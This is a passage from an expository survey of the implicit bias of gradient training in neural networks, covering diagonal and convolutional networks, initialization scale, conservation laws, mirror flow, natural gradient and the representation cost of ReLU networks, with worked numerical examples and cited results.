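When the weights are the coefficients, gradient flow finds the interpolating weights nearest to its starting point. Woodworth and colleagues show that under the parametrization studied here, the nearest weights give the right limits for very large and very small α but the wrong solutions in between. In the example with α = 1, the nearest interpolating weights give (0.82, 2.09), while gradient flow reaches (0.92, 2.04). At α = 0.01, the nearest weights give b₁ ≈ 0.0004, about one-fortieth of the value gradient flow reaches. Euclidean distance in parameter space therefore doesn't explain the bias, even in this simple model.

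They also looked for the two regimes in nonlinear networks. They trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, multiplying a standard random initialization by α. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer on top of fixed random features gave a test error of 2.7%. So the networks with large starting weights did little better than a linear model on random features, as expected in the kernel regime. The standard initialization, α = 1, was just outside that regime. They tuned the learning rate separately for each α, so a poor learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap.

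### How small must the starting weights be?

A small α helps most when few features matter. Woodworth and colleagues consider a true predictor that uses r of d features, with Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy targets. The minimum-ℓ1 and minimum-Euclidean-norm solutions both fit the training data perfectly, but the first generalizes from on the order of r log d examples, while the second needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 10,000, r log d is about 46. In their simulations, α had to be extremely small when there were barely enough examples for the ℓ1 solution to generalize, but a modest number of extra examples allowed a much larger α. A small α also slows training, because the weights start near zero, and the gradient is zero when all weights are zero.

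Their bounds guarantee a solution within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest squared Euclidean norm when α grows like a power of 1/ε, but they guarantee the same for the smallest ℓ1 norm only when α is exponentially small in 1/ε. In the running example with ε = 0.01, the bounds on α are about 30 for the Euclidean norm and about 10⁻⁷¹ for the ℓ1 norm.

The ℓ1 bound requires a much smaller α than this example needs, since α = 0.03 already comes within 1%. Q is nearly proportional to the ℓ1 norm for *all* coefficient vectors at once only if α is exponentially small, but a much larger α may be enough for a particular dataset. Matt and Stöger (2025) proved matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed dataset with a unique minimum-ℓ1 solution in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*. In the notation used here, the distance from gradient flow's limit to that solution shrinks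 like (α²)^(1−ϱ), where 0 ≤ ϱ < 1.

The number ϱ measures how close other interpolating solutions come to being as good as the best one. Any change to the coefficients that keeps the fit increases the absolute values of the unused coefficients and may reduce those of the used ones, and ϱ is the largest ratio of reduction to increase among all such changes. In the example, raising b₁ by 2 allows b₂ to fall by 1, so ϱ = 1/2 and the error is proportional to α. The table shows this proportionality, with b₁ falling tenfold between α = 0.1 and α = 0.01.

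Noisy data can bring ϱ close to 1, which makes convergence very slow. Matt and Stöger simulated 60 examples with 300 features, five of which mattered. With 3% noise, starting weights of about 0.0003 were still not small enough for the two-layer network to estimate the true coefficients as accurately as the minimum-ℓ1 solution. Networks with three or more layers matched that solution's accuracy from larger starting weights.

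### What depth changes

With D layers, each coefficient is w₊ᴰ − w₋ᴰ. Woodworth and colleagues proved that for every D ≥ 3 gradient flow still minimizes an explicit function Q, whose limits are again the Euclidean norm for large α and the ℓ1 norm for small α. They call the second limit surprising because an explicit penalty on the squared weights would penalize Σ|bᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparsity more strongly as depth increases.

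Depth does change how quickly the solution approaches the ℓ1 limit. In a two-layer network, a small weight grows at a rate proportional to its size. In a three-layer network, the rate is proportional to the square of its size, so growth accelerates more and the first coefficient to grow away from zero ends up further ahead of the others. In the running example, when both networks start with αᴰ = 0.0001, the two-layer network ends with b₁ ≈ 0.016 and the three-layer network with b₁ ≈ 0.0007, even though the three-layer network's starting weights are larger (0.046 against 0.01). Matt and Stöger proved that for D ≥ 3 the error is proportional to αᴰ, whatever the value of ϱ, although the constant grows as ϱ approaches 1.

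These results assume that all weights start at the same value. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for deep networks and finds that the relative sizes of the initial weights matter even as their overall scale goes to zero. The paper describes training as a race between coefficients that all start near zero. The time each coefficient needs before it grows is a distance divided by a speed. The relative sizes of its initial weights set the distance, and the correlation of its feature with the remaining error sets the speed. The first coefficient to finish grows quickly, and the network fits the data as well as it can with that feature. This changes the remaining error, and the race resumes among the other coefficients.

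The result is a *weighted* ℓ1 norm, which gives smaller weights to coefficients with shorter distances. In one problem with two training examples and four features, minimizing the ordinary ℓ1 norm gives a sparse solution that uses features 3 and 4, with coefficients 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the weight on the first coefficient gives an equally sparse solution that uses features 1 and 4, with coefficients 1.0 and −0.71.

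Zhao and colleagues analyse only gradient flow. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the theory of diagonal networks of any depth to gradient descent and SGD with finite steps. They treat both methods as slightly perturbed mirror descent and give conditions on the step sizes.

### Convolutional networks and sparsity in frequency

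Diagonal networks are not very practical, but a change of coordinates turns a linear convolutional network into one. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks whose filters are as wide as the input and wrap around at its end. The Fourier transform rewrites a coefficient vector b as a sum of waves, with one number b̂ for each frequency. In these coordinates, a convolution multiplies each frequency by its own number without mixing frequencies, so the network is diagonal.

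They train on separable data with the exponential loss, so their results again concern the direction of the predictor. For the networks they study, the relevant penalty on a predictor is the smallest squared weight norm that can produce it. In a diagonal network with L layers, a coefficient bᵢ is a product of L weights. Their squares have the smallest sum when all have the same absolute value, and that sum is L|bᵢ|^(2/L). The three architectures therefore have different penalties:

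| Architecture | Smallest squared weight norm for a predictor b |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, L layers | L‖b‖^(2/L) |
| Diagonal, L layers | L Σ\|bᵢ\|^(2/L) |
| Convolutional, L layers | L Σ\|b̂ᵢ\|^(2/L) |

The fully connected penalty depends only on the Euclidean length of b and increases with it, so these networks still learn the Euclidean maximum-margin predictor at every depth. For two-layer convolutional networks, the penalty is proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the frequencies, so training favours predictors that use few frequencies. Deeper convolutional networks have an exponent below 1, which favours sparsity more strongly but makes the problem non-convex. The theorem then guarantees only a point that meets the first-order conditions, which may not be optimal.

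For example, suppose the input (1, 2) has label +1 and each network has two layers. The fully connected network converges to the direction (1, 2) and the diagonal network to (0, 1). With two coordinates, the frequency coefficients of b are (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₁ − b₂)/√2. The input's coefficients are 3/√2 and −1/√2. Since the first is larger in absolute value, the predictor that fits the label with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients uses only the first frequency, so the convolutional network converges to the direction (1, 1). On the input (3, −2), the convolutional network predicts +1 and the other two predict −1.

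Gunasekar and colleagues first show that the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for smallest weight norm. Such a point can correspond to a predictor that is not special in function space, so they prove the result for predictors separately. They also assume that the loss reaches zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Yun and colleagues replace some of these assumptions with conditions on the starting weights, but for diagonal and convolutional networks they still assume that the gradient with respect to b converges in direction. They originally claimed to have removed that assumption too, but later corrected the claim.

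For regression, Yun and colleagues proved that deep fully connected networks approach the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero. Small initial weights therefore lead to sparse coefficients in a diagonal network but not in a fully connected one.

### Starting scale and training accuracy in classification

*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) shows that whether a network stays in the kernel regime depends on both the starting scale α and how far training has reduced the loss. For any fixed training time, a large enough α keeps the network close to its kernel approximation, but for any fixed α, long enough training takes it out of the kernel regime. This reconciles two results that seem to conflict. In regression, a large enough α keeps a network in the kernel regime, while in classification,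 α doesn't affect which margin problem describes the limit.

With the exponential loss, reaching a loss of ε requires scores of about log(1/ε), so the coefficients must grow as ε shrinks. The network leaves the kernel regime when the coefficients become comparable to the starting scale αᴰ. Moroshko and colleagues proved that, as α grows, training maximizes the Euclidean margin if log(1/ε) is much smaller than αᴰ, a margin defined by Q if the two are proportional, and the ℓ1 margin if log(1/ε) is much larger. A single long run can therefore pass through the whole range of solutions that regression reaches only by varying α.

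The last two results also require, roughly, that the examples nearest the boundary stay the same during this part of training. In simulations of three-layer networks where this condition failed, the classifier first followed the predicted path and then turned towards a solution with a smaller Σ|bᵢ|^(2/3).

Suppose we train a two-layer diagonal network from α = 1 on the running example, with the input (1, 2) labeled +1. The ratio b₁/b₂ is 0.5 for the Euclidean maximum margin and 0 for the ℓ1 maximum margin. At a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, the network's ratio is still 0.29. The loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰ for the ratio to reach about 0.006, the value in the last row of the earlier table.

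Moroshko and colleagues found similar magnitudes on a dataset of three points. Starting from α = 1, a two-layer network came close to the ℓ1 limit only at a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Starting from α = 100, it left the kernel regime only at a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. With greater depth and smaller starting weights, the loss did not have to be as small, but at ordinary starting scales and training losses neither limit described the classifier well.

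## When can training be described in function space alone?

In the networks discussed so far, the gradient changes the function through the matrix JJᵀ, which depends on the weights. To describe training without the weights, we need a rule that gives the function's next change from the current function, the data and fixed information about the starting point. Such a rule exists when JJᵀ stays constant, as it nearly does in very wide networks. It also exists when the current function and a few quantities that training leaves unchanged together determine JJᵀ. Natural gradient descent instead changes the update so that JJᵀ cancels out.

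### Kernel gradient descent in wide networks

Suppose the tangent kernel K keeps its starting value. Let eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on the i-th training example, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Under gradient flow, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)eᵢ.

The right-hand side contains a fixed kernel and the current errors but no weights, so this is kernel gradient descent. On the training inputs, the equation becomes de/dt = −Ke, where e is the vector of errors and K is the kernel matrix. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ, the error shrinks like exp(−κt). At time 1, 0.005% of the error remains if κ = 10, but 90% remains if κ = 0.1. Training therefore fits the components with large eigenvalues first. In wide networks, these tend to be the smooth, slowly varying components of the target.

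*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) analyses why the kernel barely moves in a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. The output weights, which connect the hidden layer to the output, start at order 1/√n. The output is a sum of n terms, so changing each output weight by order 1/n in a helpful direction changes the output by order 1. Each output weight therefore changes only slightly relative to its starting size. The gradient for a weight into the hidden layer contains an output weight as a factor, so these incoming weights have smaller gradients and change the function even less. Training the output weights alone gives the same function up to an error of order 1/√n.

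### Which function does a wide network learn?

For networks with a single input, Jin and Montúfar expressed this as an explicit penalty on functions. A ReLU neuron contributes v·max(0, wx + b), which has one kink, at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by v|w|. The incoming weights hardly move, so the kinks stay close to where they started, and training can bend the function at a given x only by changing the output weights of neurons with kinks near x.

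When the kinks are fixed, the model is linear in its output weights, so gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weight changes. If k neurons with |w| = 1 share a bend of size s equally, each output weight changes by s/k, and the squared changes add up to s²/k. The same bend therefore requires a smaller sum of squared changes where there are more kinks.

In the limit of infinite width, the learned change h, the trained function minus the starting function, minimizes

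∫ h″(x)²/ζ(x) dx

among all changes that fit the data. Here ζ(x) is the density of kinks at x times the average w² of the neurons with kinks there. Jin and Montúfar proved that, with high probability, a trained network of n neurons differs from this solution by at most order 1/√n over the range of the training inputs. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many neurons.

If the incoming weights and biases start from uniform distributions and the biases have a wide enough range, ζ is constant and the minimizer is a natural cubic spline, made of cubic pieces whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet, with zero curvature at both ends. Keeping the weights small favours piecewise linear functions instead. If the incoming weights and biases both start from a standard Gaussian distribution, 1/ζ(x) is proportional to (1 + x²)², so a bend in the learned change is penalized 25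 times as heavily at x = 2 as at zero.

After t steps of training, the network approximates a smoothing spline, which minimizes the squared training error plus the curvature penalty times a number proportional to 1/t. The squared second derivative of a wave with frequency k is proportional to k⁴, so with constant ζ and many evenly spaced inputs, a wave of twice the frequency takes about 16 times as long to learn.

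Adding a straight line to h doesn't change the integral in the theorem, because a line has zero second derivative, but a network has to change its weights to produce one. Jin and Montúfar therefore state the result for targets from which they have subtracted a suitable line. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, remove the need for this adjustment for networks whose incoming weights start at +1 or −1. Their penalty has two extra terms, which depend on the slopes of h far to the left and right and on its values. They show that adding the same constant to every target can substantially change the shape of the learned function, whereas a cubic spline would only move up or down. The claim that wide ReLU networks compute cubic splines therefore needs this correction.

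When the input has several dimensions, training from a suitable initialization produces a sum of terms λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³, one for each training input xⱼ, plus a linear function. The number of coefficients depends on the number of examples and input dimensions, not on the number of neurons.

Liang and Montúfar also studied mirror flow, which is mirror descent with infinitely small steps, on the weights of wide networks. In linear models, the potential determines which interpolating solution training reaches. In an infinitely wide network, the choice of potential makes no difference within a broad class of smooth potentials that treat each weight separately, because the weights barely move and every potential in the class is nearly quadratic over such short distances. Multiplying the potential's argument by n makes the choice matter again. The weights still barely move, but the kernel now changes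 during training. For networks with absolute-value activations, the potential then determines how the penalty grows with the size of the curvature.

### Conserved quantities

At ordinary widths the kernel changes during training, but other quantities may stay constant and allow us to reconstruct it. Consider the model f(x) = uvx, with coefficient z = uv, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Gradient flow gives

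du/dt = −vg and dv/dt = −ug.

The rate of change of λ = u² − v² is −2uvg + 2uvg = 0, so λ keeps its starting value whatever the data and the loss. A function of the weights with this property is called a conservation law.

The coefficient itself changes at the rate −(u² + v²)g. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², we can eliminate both weights:

dz/dt = −√(λ² + 4z²)·g.

*Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) uses this equation as its introductory example. The equation depends only on the current coefficient, the loss and one number from the start of training.

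The earlier ReLU neuron is the same as this model on positive inputs. Its two parameter settings compute the same function, but λ is 5 at (3, 2) and about −400 at (0.3, 20), which is why the function changed at different speeds.

If |λ| is much larger than |z| throughout training, the square root is nearly constant and the model is in the kernel regime. This can happen even when the starting coefficient is tiny. With u = 10 and v = 0.001, z is 0.01, but the square root is about 100. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) similarly proved that in two-layer diagonal networks whose layers have separate weights, very unequal layers can lead to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm even when their products start close to zero. If λ = 0, the square root is 2|z|, so small coefficients change slowly and z cannot cross zero.

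### When gradient flow becomes mirror flow

A function can follow a self-contained path that is not mirror flow. In a linear network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, the coefficients b₁ = uv₁ and b₂ = uv₂ share the weight u. If the weights start at u = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0, then follow the gradient of b₁ for one unit of time and the gradient of b₂ for another, the coefficients end at (2.80, 4.32). In the opposite order, they end at (4.32, 2.80).

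Mirror flow adds up all the gradient steps in ∇ψ(b), so the final coefficients depend only on their total, not their order. Gradient flow in this network can depend on the order, so no potential ψ can reproduce it for every sequence of losses.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, made order-independence into a general condition. A parametrization is commuting if, for every pair of coefficients, moving along their two gradients in either order leads to the same weights. Equivalently, the Lie bracket

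∇²bⱼ∇bᵢ − ∇²bᵢ∇bⱼ

is zero for every pair, where ∇ and ∇² are first and second derivatives in the weights. They proved that, under technical conditions, gradient flow on a commuting parametrization is mirror flow on the coefficients. The potential depends on the parametrization and the starting weights but not on the loss. Conversely, every mirror flow with a suitable potential comes from gradient flow on some commuting parametrization.

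The condition holds when each coefficient has its own weights, which is why the diagonal networks of the last section have exact solutions. It usually fails when coefficients share weights. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow on a matrix factorization UUᵀ is not mirror flow in general, so the condition fails even for some two-layer linear networks.

Azulay and colleagues extended the mirror-flow argument to the shared-weight example with a technique they call warping. Mirror flow requires the inverse of JJᵀ to be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of some potential, and most matrix-valued functions are not Hessians. However, multiplying the inverse by a positive function of b sometimes makes it one. This changes the speed of training but not the path or its end point, provided training does not stall at the new speed.

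For the shared-weight network with u² = v₁² + v₂², the inverse of JJᵀ becomes the Hessian of ‖b‖^(3/2) after multiplication by (3/2)√‖b‖. If training starts at b₀ and fits the data, it reaches the interpolating solution that minimizes

‖b‖^(3/2) − (3/2)⟨b₀, b⟩/√‖b₀‖.

In the running example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, training the network from coefficients (0.01, 0) leads to about (1.12, 1.94). Ordinary gradient flow on the coefficients from the same start reaches (1.008, 1.996). Both endpoints approach the minimum-norm solution (1, 2) as the start shrinks to zero, but the network's does so more slowly.

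With several hidden neurons, each neuron generally needs its own change of speed, so no single time warping works for the whole network. Azulay and colleagues could still handle networks whose layers start exactly balanced, and the limit where the initialization shrinks to zero. They also extended the single-neuron result to a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a positive number instead of setting them to zero. For the leaky ReLU, they proved only that training reaches a KKT point, which may not be the minimizer.

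### Self-contained dynamics in deeper networks

Marcotte and colleagues use a weaker condition than mirror flow. They choose a summary z of the weights and call its dynamics intrinsic if z and the starting weights determine JJᵀ throughout training, where J is now the Jacobian of z. One sufficient test is that every small change in the weights alters z or a conserved quantity to first order, because z and the conserved values then determine the weights locally, and therefore JJᵀ. The shared-weight network passes this test, with the conserved quantity u² − v₁² − v₂², although it isn't commuting.

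For ReLU networks, they take z to be the path-lifting, which lists the products of the weights along paths through the network. They prove that the dynamics of z are intrinsic at any depth, even with skip connections and max-pooling, whenever no weight is zero at initialization. Continuous random initializations satisfy this condition with probability one. In standard layered networks with at least two neurons per layer, the only conservation laws are the differences, one for each hidden neuron, between the sum of its squared outgoing weights and the sum of its squared incoming weights.

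This is a weak form of function-space description because the path-lifting z retains almost everything in the weights. Its dimension is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. The path-lifting is also not the function itself, because reordering neurons changes z but not the function. The training loss depends on z through a fixed formula only as long as no hidden neuron switches on or off for any training input.

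A two-layer linear network UVᵀx can be summarized by the product Z = UVᵀ, which is exactly the function, but the dynamics of Z are usually not intrinsic. The entries of UᵀU − VᵀV are conserved, but they may not fix enough of the remaining freedom in U and V. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) count that freedom for 2 × 2 matrices. Four independent kinds of continuous change leave Z the same, but there are only three independent conservation laws, and rotating the two hidden neurons into each other has no corresponding law. They prove that every conservation law corresponds to a symmetry, at least locally, but that a symmetry may have no corresponding conservation law.

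The missing law does no harm if UᵀU − VᵀV = λI for some number λ, since rotating the hidden neurons then leaves the kernel unchanged. Marcotte and colleagues call such starts relaxed balanced. For λ = 0 the product follows

dZ/dt = −√(ZZᵀ)·G − G·√(ZᵀZ),

where G is the gradient of the loss in Z and the roots are matrix square roots. They proved that relaxed balance also suffices for deep linear networks with square matrices. In two-layer networks whose weight matrices have full rank, the condition is *necessary* for a slightly stronger version of intrinsic dynamics if the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output. Wider hidden layers remain an open case, except that with a single input and output every start works.

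With two or more hidden neurons, independent random weights are, with probability one, not exactly balanced, although matrices with many more rows than columns can be nearly balanced. Attention layers have the same difficulty because they depend on the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices, so the results for two-layer linear networks also apply to them.

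### Conservation laws in modern architectures

Which conservation laws exist depends on the activation function. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* that layers with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, have no conservation laws except constant functions, so no conserved value can replace a discarded weight in these layers.

SwiGLU layers, common in language models, apply a SiLU to one weighted sum of the inputs and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. Scaling up a neuron's weights in the second sum and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden neuron therefore has one conservation law, which preserves the difference between the squared lengths of these two weight vectors and does not involve the weights inside the SiLU.

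In each attention head, the conserved quantities are the entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO, where Q, K, V and O are the query, key, value and output matrices. Rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates according to a word's position, reduces the number of conservation laws for Q and K from 8,256 to 64 in a head of dimension 128. Mixture-of-experts layers, which send inputs to different subnetworks, keep the laws of each SwiGLU expert and conserve the sum of the gating weight vectors.

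Tran and colleagues concluded that their list for multihead attention was complete. Nguyen and Montúfar found an unjustified local step in the proof and supplied a proof that also covers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. Their proof applies near weight settings where the matrices have full rank and the heads are distinct. They also gave a complete list for many deep polynomial networks.

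All these laws hold exactly only for gradient flow. In the model uvx, one gradient descent step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g². For the neuron with weights (3, 2), the earlier step of size 0.01 changed this difference from 5 to 4.9995. In theory, the accumulated error is at most a constant multiple of the squared step size times the number of steps. Tran and colleagues observed this scaling in vision transformers and language models trained with gradient descent and SGD. Nguyen and Montúfar found that conservation in some parts of a language model can deteriorate over a long SGD run, even while the loss falls. The laws also depend on the optimizer. Sign descent on uvx conserves |u| − |v|, so there is little reason to expect Adam to conserve u² − v².

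### Natural gradient

Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, measures a step by how much it changes the function. Choose a set of inputs, let J be the Jacobian of the outputs on them, and let g be the gradient of the loss in those outputs. A small weight change Δθ changes the outputs by JΔθ. Replacing ‖Δθ‖² with ‖JΔθ‖² in the description of a gradient step gives

Δθ = −η(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg.

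For models that output probabilities, the usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the Fisher information matrix replaces JᵀJ. With the squared measure, the outputs change by −ηPg, where P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ projects onto the output changes that the weights can produce. A smooth, invertible change of weight coordinates replaces J with JR for some invertible matrix R, which leaves the achievable output changes, and therefore P, the same. With infinitely small steps, the function then follows the same path in both coordinate systems.

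This independence is only approximate when steps are finite. For the neuron with output 6 and target 7, a natural gradient step with η = 1 should move the output by exactly 1, but the output reaches 7.036 from weights (3, 2) and 7.00004 from (0.3, 20). The difference comes from the curvature of the map from weights to outputs, and it shrinks with the square of the step size. The two weight settings still agree far better than under ordinary gradient descent.

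Practical versions also add a damping term, replacing JᵀJ with JᵀJ + εI to avoid very large steps. The term εI measures distance in the weights, so training depends on the parametrization again. An output component with tangent-kernel eigenvalue κ moves at κ/(κ + ε) of its undamped rate. For the neuron with ε = 100, this fraction is 12% at (3, 2) and 80% at (0.3, 20). When ε is much larger than every eigenvalue, training is ordinary gradient descent with a smaller step size.

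Redundant weights make JᵀJ impossible to invert. The usual remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest weight step that produces the desired output change. If the redundancy comes only from symmetries such as rescaling a ReLU neuron, the choice of step does not affect the function's path in continuous time. But if the chosen inputs are only the training inputs, an overparameterized model has more redundancy, because many weight changes have the same effect on the training outputs but different effects elsewhere.

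In the linear example, if we measure the change in the function only on the input (1, 2), natural gradient descent from zero reaches the same predictors as gradient descent, so doubling the unit of the second feature still changes the solution.

Measuring the change over the whole distribution of inputs removes this dependence. If the two features have mean zero and equal variance in the old unit and are uncorrelated, natural gradient reaches the predictor (1, 2) in both units, which is the fit with the smallest average squared output. But in a much more flexible model, the fit with the smallest average change would alter the function only very close to the training inputs. Useful predictions elsewhere would have to come from the starting function or from limits on which functions the model can represent.

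## What functions do small weights favour?

One way to limit a flexible model is to keep its weights small. In the linear networks discussed earlier, the smallest squared weight norm that could produce a predictor acted as a penalty on it, and the architecture determined the form of the penalty. In nonlinear networks, a penalty on weights also becomes a penalty on functions. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, this penalty measures how much the function bends.

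### From a penalty on weights to a penalty on functions

The representation cost of a function is the smallest weight norm with which an architecture can compute it. For a network with D layers of weights, let C(θ) be the sum of the squared weights divided by D. The representation cost is then

R(f) = min C(θ) over all θ with f(·; θ) = f.

A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so its depth is D = 2. Each neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum, and for now biases are not penalised. The width is unlimited. A function f also has a finite representation cost if networks can approximate it ever more closely while their norm stays bounded, even if no finite network computes it exactly.

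Suppose training minimizes L(θ) + λC(θ), where L is the loss and C is the squared norm of the weights, as in weight decay. The loss depends only on the function f that the weights compute, so among all weights that compute f, those with the smallest norm give the lowest total. If R(f) is that smallest squared norm, minimizing over weights is the same as minimizing L(f) + λR(f) over functions. As λ shrinks to zero, the minimizer approaches an interpolating function with the smallest R.

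This argument applies to explicit minimization of the norm. We can't infer from it where gradient descent ends when nothing penalizes the weights, and gradient descent doesn't always end at a function of smallest norm.

### One input and one hidden layer

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out R exactly for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and unlimited width. If f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes of f far to the left and far to the right, then

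R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes of slope at its kinks.

The first step is to balance the two layers. A neuron a·max(0, wx + b) contributes ½(a² + w²) to half the sum of squared weights. Among the rescalings that leave the function unchanged, this contribution is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |a||w|. The neuron from earlier, with outgoing weight 3 and incoming weight 2, contributes 6.5. The equivalent setting (0.3, 20) contributes about 200, and the equivalent setting with both weights equal to √6 contributes the minimum, 6.

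Next, we rescale every neuron so that w is +1 or −1. Each neuron's penalty is then |a|, and the total is Σ|aⱼ|, so the squared penalty on two layers has become an ℓ1 penalty on one. This also makes the problem convex in the function, although it isn't convex in the original weights.

The last step is to differentiate f twice, which gives its changes in slope. A right-facing neuron a·max(0, x − t) has slope zero before t and a after it. A left-facing neuron a·max(0, t − x) has slope −a before t and zero after it. In both cases the slope rises by a at t, so the output weights of the neurons with kinks at t add up to the slope change of f there. Therefore Σ|aⱼ| is at least ∫|f″|.

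Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are active, so their output weights sum to f′(+∞). Far to the left, only the left-facing ones are active, so their output weights sum to −f′(−∞). The difference between these two sums is f′(+∞) + f′(−∞), and Σ|aⱼ| is at least the absolute value of this difference, which gives the second lower bound.

A network can reach the larger of the two bounds. At a kink with slope change s, we can split s between a right-facing and a left-facing neuron without raising the cost, as long as both parts have the same sign as s. Changing the split adds a linear function to the output. If no such split gives the right linear part, we need extra pairs of neurons with opposite signs, which raise the cost to exactly |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. The extreme case is f(x) = x, which has no kinks, but which a network has to build as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), at a cost of 2.

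### Several functions can share the smallest cost

Consider the training points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3). Joining them with straight lines, and extending the first and last pieces, gives the linear spline

3 − max(0, 2 − x) − max(0, 1 − x).

The function's slope falls from 2 to 1 at x = 1 and from 1 to 0 at x = 2, so the integral is 2. The outer slopes also sum to 2, so the cost is 2. Every interpolating function has a cost of at least 2, because its average slope must be 2 between the first two points and 0 between the last two.

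The simpler function min(2x, 3) also fits all four points. It has a single kink at x = 1.5, where the slope falls by 2, and one neuron computes it: 3 − 2·max(0, 1.5 − x). That neuron's output weight is −2, so the total absolute output weight is again 2. The total is also 2 for a function that follows a parabola between x = 1 and x = 2, with its slope falling steadily from 2 to 0, even though representing the parabola exactly takes infinitely many neurons.

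The functions with the smallest weight norm all agree outside the interval from 1 to 2. Inside it, the slope may fall from 2 to 0 in any way that gives the right total rise, and the prediction at x = 1.5 can be anything from 2.5 to 3. Minimizing the weight norm therefore need not determine a unique function.

Savarese and colleagues proved that no interpolating function has a lower cost than the linear spline with suitably chosen outer slopes. Other functions can match that cost, as they showed by fitting ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden neurons and a very small weight penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but one network's function turned gradually where the other's had a sharp corner.

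The penalty for very wide networks in the kernel regime was on f″ squared, so one sharp bend added much more to it than many slight ones. Only the total amount of bending matters here, because this penalty uses the absolute value of f″.

### Penalizing the biases

Leaving the biases out of the penalty may look like a technical convenience, but it is the reason for the ties. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, include them. Balancing a neuron now gives a cost of |a|√(w² + b²). Since its kink is at t = −b/w, this equals |a||w|√(1 + t²), so a bend costs more the further it is from zero. With an added linear function that carries no penalty, the representation cost becomes

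∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

The table compares four functions that fit the four points, including the natural cubic spline familiar from the kernel regime.

| Function | Prediction at 1.5 | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalized biases | Integral of f″ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spline | 2.5 | 2 | 3.65 | infinite |
| Parabola between 1 and 2 | 2.75 | 2 | 3.62 | 4 |
| min(2x, 3) | 3 | 2 | 3.61 | infinite |
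| Natural cubic spline | 2.65 | 2.4 | 4.43 | 2.4 |

The function with one kink now has the smallest penalty, because √(1 + x²) is a convex function of x. For the functions that tied at a penalty of 2, the data fix both the total slope change and its average position, 1.5. The function with one kink puts the whole change at 1.5, and spreading the change around that position would raise the average of √(1 + x²) and therefore the penalty.

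Boursier and Flammarion proved that exactly one interpolating function minimises this penalty. They also proved that this function has the fewest kinks of any interpolating function, unless the data contain six or more consecutive points along which the linear spline keeps bending the same way. In that case, it can have more kinks than necessary. A function with few kinks can still have many active neurons, since many neurons can share a kink.

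Boursier and Flammarion tested this by training networks with 200 hidden neurons. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty left them out, the kinks were scattered, and part of the function was almost smooth. But when the starting weights were small, both penalties gave sparse functions. They think this happens because training implicitly favours small biases, since gradient steps update biases like any other weights.

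The preference for few kinks depends on where the data lie. If we moved all four points 100 units to the right, √(1 + x²) would be almost a straight line over the data. The difference in cost between the linear spline and the one-kink function would shrink from 0.045 to about 0.0000002, too little to matter in practice.

### Several inputs

With one input, a neuron bends the function at a single point. With d inputs, the neuron a·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − b) bends it along the whole hyperplane ⟨w, x⟩ = b, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. We can again rescale so that w has length 1 and the penalty is Σ|aⱼ|. Recovering the output weights from the function is difficult because the hyperplanes of different neurons cross.

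Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* using the Radon transform, which takes a function and returns its integral over every hyperplane. CT scanners use the same transform. Each X-ray measures the total density along one line, and inverting the transform recovers the density at each point.

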